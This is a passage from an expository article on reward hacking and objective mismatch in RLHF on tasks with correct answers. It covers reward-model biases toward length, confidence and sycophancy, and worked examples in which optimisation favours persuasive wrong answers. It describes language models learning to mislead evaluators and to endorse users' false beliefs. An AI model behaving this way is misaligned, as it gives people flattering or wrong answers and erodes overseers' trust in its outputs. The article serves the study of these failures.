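# Reward hacking and objective mismatch when human-preference training is used on tasks with correct answers

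## How preference training works and what an answer key adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same request, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with that network. The method suits requests for which nobody can write down a rule for a good response, such as requests for a short story or tactful advice. Developers also use it on models that must solve arithmetic problems, classify documents and write programs, where a response can be right or wrong regardless of what people think of it. On these tasks, the score can rise while the share of right answers stays the same or falls. Researchers discuss this problem as reward hacking, which refers to the effect of optimising a flawed score,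 and as objective mismatch, which refers to the gaps between parts of the training process that allow the flaw.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the method its familiar form when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 was trained to imitate the contractors' written responses on a set of about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. To provide its training data, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36 pairs). In the third, reinforcement learning, the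 language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. During this step the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adopt. It gives each of two responses a hidden score, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and turns the scores into a probability:

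$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks the first response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The function $r^*(x,y)$ gives a score to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and these scores are assumed to drive the choice. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

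Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers fit a network $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response that the person chose, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. The loss shrinks as winners pull ahead of losers. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt changes nothing. The scale therefore has no mark above which a response counts as correct. Nor does the loss contain the reason for a choice: a win on tone and a win on accuracy push the weights in the same way.

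The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the penalty, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength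 of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$. If $r_\phi$ is one point higher for one response than for another, full optimisation multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Optimisation favours true responses only to the extent that $r_\phi$ scores them higher.

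In practice, developers approximate the solution in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy's weights in small steps, with a clip that limits how much the policy gains from any one large change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, using a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the objective above. Best-of-n sampling, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also calls rejection sampling or reranking, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

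### One response, two things to judge

A task has a verifiable answer when a fixed procedure can extract the final answer from a response and determine whether it is correct. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes this procedure as two functions, one that extracts the prediction from the text and one that checks it. The check uses an answer key, which may be a list of labels or a set of tests that a program has to pass. People also make these keys and can make mistakes in them, but they fix each key before the model writes anything, so a persuasive response cannot change what counts as correct.

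Suppose the task is to label a film review as positive or negative and explain the label. The review reads, "Two hours of shouting and rubber monsters, and I wouldn't cut a second." The answer key labels it positive. One response might answer "Positive" and explain that the reviewer lists what sound like faults but wants to keep all of them. A longer response might answer "Negative" and discuss the noise, the cheap effects and the weary tone of the opening. A third might answer "Positive" because rubber monsters are always popular. The quality of the rationale, or explanation, can vary independently of whether the label is correct. A few lines of code can check the label, but the key doesn't cover the rationale, so somebody has to read it.

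Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small chat model, Llama 2 7B, on a task of this kind, using the film-review dataset SST-2. When the reward depended only on matching the true label, the model got 96.4% of the test labels right, and GPT-4o scored its written analyses at 3.48 out of 5. When the reward came from a reward model trained on GPT-4o's rankings of whole responses, accuracy was lower, at 89.7%, but the analyses scored higher, at 4.10. The analysis score is a rough measure of the prose, because GPT-4o judged the correctness of the answer as well as the logic, and scored only 100 responses from each model.

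### Three rewards where one might expect one

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to conflate when they talk about "the reward". Correctness ($R^*$) is what the developers want; for the film review, it is 1 if the label is "positive" and 0 otherwise. The human verdict ($R^{\text{human}}$) is what a person with limited time concludes, and a hurried reader could well accept the long paragraph about noise and cheap effects. The training proxy ($R^{\text{train}}$) is the automatic score that the optimiser raises. It is normally a reward model fitted to human verdicts, so it inherits their mistakes and adds errors of its own.

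Their programming experiment measured these distances. The benchmark, APPS, has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. In a pilot study, participants judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers used a proxy reward in training that required a program to pass only the two easiest tests. That proxy correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. Full correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. A developer choosing between the two rewards by their agreement with people would have picked the two-test proxy, even though full correctness is the better measure of whether a program works.

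### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They then ask when this could happen at all. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

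$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

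The robot either cleans each room or does not, so there are eight policies to compare. If policies can also act at random, as language models do, almost no proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

The film review example shows how demanding that is. A reward model might give 3 points to a correct label with a good rationale, 1 point to a correct label alone, and 0 points to a wrong label. It never scores a wrong response above a correct one. Yet a policy that always gives the correct label alone averages 1 point at 100% accuracy, while a policy that gives a correct label with a good rationale half the time and a wrong label the other half averages 1.5 points at 50% accuracy. The reward is hackable with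 respect to accuracy because it rewards something besides the label.

Training will not necessarily end up at 50%. The policy that scores highest on this reward is right every time and explains itself well, and an optimiser might find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. The outcome depends on which improvements the optimiser reaches first. The risk is real if the model learns to write better prose more easily than it learns better judgement, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

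*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the formal definition of reward hacking as canonical, but other writers use the term more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies it to any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, including the use of bugs in the training environment. Wen and colleagues count it as hacking when the proxy score improves a good deal and correctness does not improve. Their usage is the most practical for tasks with answer keys, because a training run that raises only the proxy score has failed at its purpose.

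### Objective mismatch

The formal definition takes the two rewards as given. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) ask how developers come to optimise the wrong one. They take the term "objective mismatch" from a branch of robotics and control in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and then uses the predictions to plan. The most accurate predictor may not produce the best plans. They argue that in RLHF the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation have separate goals, and that each link between them relies on an assumption that can fail.

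The assumption linking the reward model to the policy is that the policy improves as long as its reward goes up. But the reward model learned to rank a fixed collection of responses, while training pushes the policy toward whatever responses score highly. Lambert and Calandra add that developers spend extra computing power to find "stable" runs, in which reward keeps rising, and a reward that is easy to increase may not track evaluation results.

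Developers usually grade a reward model by the share of held-out human choices it predicts, and Lambert and Calandra put the best figures between 60% and 75%. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model that scores in the low seventies predicts a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would. The score doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements come from differences in taste or factual errors.

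For the link between policy and evaluation to hold, the optimiser has to learn from the reward without damaging the model's existing abilities. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch, but that the mismatch is easiest to see there because anyone can plot reward and evaluation results side by side. For example, contractors much preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, yet Ouyang and colleagues saw performance drop during RLHF training on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

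*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that argues for these links without measuring them. It accepts that DPO narrows the gap between reward model and policy by merging the two, but how to choose comparisons and evaluations remains as unsettled as before. Its conclusion suggests that a deeper cause is the lack of any formal objective for human preferences.

### What the key makes measurable

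Half of the film-review task has a formal objective, so a researcher with the answer key can test each link by counting. To compare the reward model with the evaluation, the researcher gives the reward model a right and a wrong response to each of many reviews and counts how often the right one scores higher. Repeating the count on responses from late in training shows whether the scores still separate right from wrong on the kind of responses the policy now produces. Plotting accuracy on unseen reviews against average reward shows whether the policy is improving at the task or only on the proxy.

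Without an answer key, researchers need a weaker substitute for the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model. Both describe a point in the KL divergence past which further optimisation can do harm. This design produces clean curves, but the gold standard is itself a learned score. Using human judges instead may not solve the problem, because Wen and colleagues argue that they may wrongly favour the same outputs as the proxy trained on their judgments. An answer key avoids both weaknesses because its labels, such as "positive", are fixed in advance.

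A key also lets developers drop the reward model and reward the policy directly for correct answers, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) and much other recent work call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But keys cover only part of what people want from a language model. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the requests in the InstructGPT data, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and *R-Align* (2026) still describes RLHF as indispensable in subjective domains. Even in the film-review task, the key doesn't cover the rationale. If a model's accuracy drops from 96% to 90% while its explanations improve, scoring against the key captures only the drop in accuracy.

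## What human comparisons teach a reward model about correctness

Developers train a reward model without the answer key, so it can learn about correctness only from people's choices between responses. Many of those choices give no information about correctness. If two responses both label a film review "positive", a person can only choose between them on explanation, tone or layout. Such a pair, with matching final answers but different rationales, is rationale-sensitive. A label-sensitive pair has two different final answers, one of them correct. Only these pairs can show how much people value a right answer.

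### Pairs that share an answer

Rationale-sensitive pairs are common when both responses come from a competent model. If a model labels 95% of film reviews correctly and makes its errors independently, two of its responses to the same review will share a label 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). They will share a label more often if the errors cluster on hard reviews.

A reward with two features shows what these pairs do to training. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $s$ be 1 for polished writing and 0 for plain writing, and let the reward be

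$$r = a\,c + b\,s.$$

For one comparison, write $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ for the winner's features minus the loser's. The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient for $a$ are

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(a\,\Delta c + b\,\Delta s), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = -\big(1-\sigma(a\,\Delta c + b\,\Delta s)\big)\,\Delta c.$$

When both answers are right or both are wrong, $\Delta c = 0$, so the gradient for $a$ is zero and the comparison can change only $b$, whichever answer the person chose.

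In 900 of 1,000 hypothetical comparisons, the answers match but one response is better written, and people choose the better-written one 80% of the time. In the other 100, the writing is equally good but one answer is wrong, and people choose the right one 70% of the time. The best fit gives better writing a weight of $b = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ and correctness a weight of $a = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A polished wrong answer scores 1.39 and a plain right answer scores 0.85, so the fitted model predicts that people will choose the wrong one about 63% of the time.

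That ranking comes from the choices people made, not from the 900-to-100 split. With the same split, if people had chosen the right answer in 90 of the 100 label-sensitive pairs, $a$ would be 2.20 and the polished wrong answer would win only 31% of the time. When the formula matches the way people choose, imbalance makes $a$ imprecise without biasing it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.4 to 1.3 for $a$ and 1.2 to 1.5 for $b$. More data with the same split would narrow both intervals around the same values.

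Real training weakens the reward model further, mostly by lowering $a$. If random mistakes flip a fifth of the labels on the 100 label-sensitive pairs, the right answer's share of wins drops from 70% to 62%, $a$ drops to 0.49, and the polished wrong answer wins 71% of the time. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. Adding $10(a^2+b^2)$ to the total loss cuts $a$ by almost half, to 0.45, but cuts $b$ only to 1.22, because 900 comparisons determine $b$ and only 100 determine $a$. A network too small to do the arithmetic in a maths problem also has no internal signal for $c$ that it could weight, though it can easily detect length and layout in any response.

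Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the same point about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Only mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the false belief and the other corrects it, can make the rewards for endorsing and correcting differ. They prove that, in a well-specified fit, endorsement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it over a correction are positive. This differs from a majority vote. Suppose an endorsing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time and a tenth only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons on average, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the corrections get the higher average reward. For a misspecified fit, they prove a weaker result, which requires people's preference for endorsement to exceed a bound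 that grows with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

### What people go by when they cannot check

How often people choose the right answer depends largely on whether they can recognise it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models. Other crowdworkers marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

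In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers also underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in text written without a tone instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious text. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, but this could be because good text sounds confident. The deliberate change of tone is stronger evidence that tone affected crowdworkers' judgments, though it relies on the researchers' own error markings being correct.

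The evidence on length is more ambiguous. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers built outputs to different levels of quality, and annotators chose the better output more often than chance. About 66% of that advantage over chance was associated with length. But the better outputs tended to be longer, so an annotator who judged only quality would have produced some of the same association.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied agreement with the user in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by fitting a larger version of the two-feature model above. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's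 beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

They then tested people on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish for flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes. It is more likely that they were persuaded by a well-written false response they could not check.

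Newer data weaken the claim that people reward agreement for its own sake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

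Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as true factual claims. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that, across 1,404 requests for personal advice, the preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

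These results shift some of the blame from the annotators to the mix of examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to favor agreement in general. If the agreeable response is also the correct one in most pairs, the model has little basis for learning which of the two features to reward, so the dataset needs pairs in which the agreeable response is wrong.

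### How reward models magnify the cues

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as they could. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

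Their training data showed the same tendencies, but only weakly. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response used it. The reward models learned a strong preference from this slight one, but they did not exaggerate every preference. People liked lists in both the experiment and the training data, and the reward models disagreed with them about lists in only about 15% of cases. The reward models also chose flattering responses about as often as people did. Commercial language models acting as judges chose flattering responses roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, which is a concern for developers who replace human comparisons with a model's.

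These pairs had no answer key, so the disagreements show a departure from human taste, which may or may not involve a factual error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested correctness directly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a right answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a longer version of the right answer (477 words). Five reward models scored all three. A reward model that judged only correctness would rank the short and long right answers above the wrong one equally often.

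| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Verbose right answer beats wrong one | Verbose right answer beats wrong one, after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, performed no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. Its 83.7% on verbose answers comes from a preference for length rather than mathematical ability. The four newer reward models penalize length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the resulting penalty was large enough to rank many wrong answers above right ones. It lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

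The same reward models also penalise hedged answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers to questions from four benchmarks. The models then ranked the correct answer above an unhedged wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. This matches the bias Hosking and colleagues measured in people, who miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident.

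A reward model can score agreement with the user above a correct answer that it would otherwise rank first. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. In the earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a bare correction, which is close to the plain right answer in the worked example, 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually strong, though, because the researchers had used another reward model to choose each one from 4,096 attempts.

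### When training amplifies agreement

A biased score matters only if optimisation acts on it. Shapira and colleagues derive when this happens for a user with a false belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model endorses the belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its endorsing responses, $m_0$ the average over its correcting responses, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Full optimisation of the RLHF objective changes the probability of endorsement by

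$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Suppose every endorsement scores half a point more than every correction and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then raises a reference model's rate of endorsing the belief from 30% to 54%, but it raises a rate of 1% to only 2.7%, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the reference model almost always responds the same way. Very high scores strongly affect both averages, so a few endorsements with such scores can make $m_1$ larger than $m_0$ even if corrections have a higher mean score.

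To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses endorsing the user's view and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, best-of-n sampling made endorsement more frequent on those prompts as n grew, and less frequent on the rest. A reward model can therefore favour corrections on most questions and still make a policy more sycophantic on a large minority.

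### Removing a bias from the score

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character of a response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the worse response has it in hard pairs. For the reward model FsfairX, the penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 49.8% to 59.6% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 82.4%. A more flexible correction, which estimates the effect of length by regression, reached 80.1% on hard pairs but fell to 59.6% on easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3% because the gain on hard pairs was offset by new errors on easy ones.

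Shinoda and colleagues propose a more targeted edit. They identify the neurons most correlated with five stylistic features and hold their activity at typical values. This avoided the loss on easy pairs, but it did not improve FsfairX's results on hard pairs.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation. They average its activations on verbose answers, subtract the average on concise ones, and treat the difference as the direction that encodes length. Removing that direction from each new response's activations produced the last column of the table above. The four newer models regained 2 to 19 points on verbose answers. DeBERTa fell to 46.6% because its scores had depended only on length. In the worked example, setting $b$ to zero likewise leaves $a$ at 0.85. Debiasing can uncover what a reward model has learned about correctness from the comparisons, but it cannot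 add to it. When Fein and colleagues used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Their method also reduced the penalty on hedging, but it failed on sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models with added pairs in which the originally chosen response beats a rejected response rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models already favored flattery less than people did, and the extra pairs widened the gap.

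Correcting several features together works better than correcting one. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate adjustment for each of several features, then selects and combines the ones that most affect scores on a new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, in which style favors the wrong response, rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two retraining methods. The edited models still misranked about four in ten of these pairs.

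Shapira and colleagues propose a correction only for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that endorse a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep endorsement from becoming more frequent than in the reference model. In the example with a half-point advantage, it is half a point. On a task with an answer key, developers can look up whether the user's suggestion is false, but they still need a detector for endorsement, and a policy might learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it.

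### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a bias in the reward can work as intended and still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and varied its strength, with four runs at each setting. Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Over the same range, accuracy on the open-ended trivia questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether its answers were correct.

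Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between features. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already give higher scores to answers without hedges. Training that had made responses longer now made them more confident. The experiment doesn't establish that higher confidence lowered accuracy, since shortening the responses may have done so by itself. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

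Checking the reward model more thoroughly on a fixed set of responses cannot solve this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can look identical on such a set, even to someone who knows the true reward of every response. The difference appears only in the responses a policy produces after optimisation, and it can depend on the reference model from which training starts. They recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. These tests would still miss changes in any feature that isn't measured. None of the 30 published debiasing works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

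## How optimisation widens the gap between reward and accuracy

A reward model gives a response the same score before and after the policy trains against it. Training changes how often the policy writes each response, including the ones the reward model scores too highly. A persuasive wrong answer with an inflated score does little damage when it makes up one response in 20, but far more when it makes up most of them.

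### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Rafailov and colleagues, in the appendix to their DPO paper, then define a new distribution:

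$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + r/\beta = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, and substituting this into the expression above leaves

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big] - \log Z(x).$$

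$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model's probabilities reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence for each response. A response that the reference model never produces still has zero probability, whatever its reward, but a rare response can become the most common one if its reward is high enough relative to $\beta$.

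### Three responses to one problem

Suppose a reference model answers a maths problem correctly 60% of the time, which earns a reward of 1. It gives an unpersuasive wrong answer 35% of the time, which earns 0, and a persuasive wrong answer 5% of the time, which earns 2. The persuasive wrong answer earns the most because the reward model was trained on the judgements of people who could not always check the answers they read.

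When $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of a correct answer by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, of a plain wrong answer by 1, and of a persuasive wrong answer by $e^4 \approx 54.6$. The products are 4.43, 0.35 and 2.73. Dividing each by their sum, 7.51, gives the new probabilities in the third row of this table.

| $\beta$ | Mean reward | Correct | Plain wrong | Persuasive wrong | KL divergence |
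|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 18% | 0.2% | 82% | 2.06 |

At first, optimisation mostly removes plain wrong answers, and both correct answers and persuasive wrong answers become more common. Once few plain wrong answers remain, the policy can raise its reward only by replacing correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. The mean reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the mean reward would see steady progress.

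The turning point follows from the formula. Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, and let $\bar r_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average rewards of its right and wrong answers. As $1/\beta$ grows, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{d(1/\beta)} = A(1-A)\big(\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

Wrong answers from the reference model average only 0.25 points, compared with 1 for correct answers, so accuracy rises at first as $\beta$ falls. When $\beta$ reaches about 1.03, half of the wrong answers are persuasive, and wrong answers also average 1 point. Accuracy peaks there at 69.4%.

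Given one right and one wrong answer from the reference model, the reward model scores the right one higher 87.5% of the time. Given one of each from the policy trained with $\beta = 0.25$, it does so only about 0.2% of the time, although the score it gives each answer has not changed.

### When accuracy falls and when it does not

As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce. Accuracy approaches the share of those responses that are correct, which is zero if they are all wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues, in more general terms, that what matters is how faithful the proxy reward is among high-quality responses, and that averages over all responses can miss this.

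A reward for persuasive writing does not have to lower accuracy. Suppose 12.5% of right answers are persuasive, the same share as among wrong answers in the example, and the reward gives 1 point for correctness plus 2 for persuasiveness. A persuasive wrong answer still beats a plain right one, by 2 points to 1. But a persuasive right answer now gets 3. Because $e^{(a+b)/\beta} = e^{a/\beta}e^{b/\beta}$, the factor for style multiplies right and wrong answers equally and cancels, which leaves

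$$A = \frac{p\,e^{a/\beta}}{p\,e^{a/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

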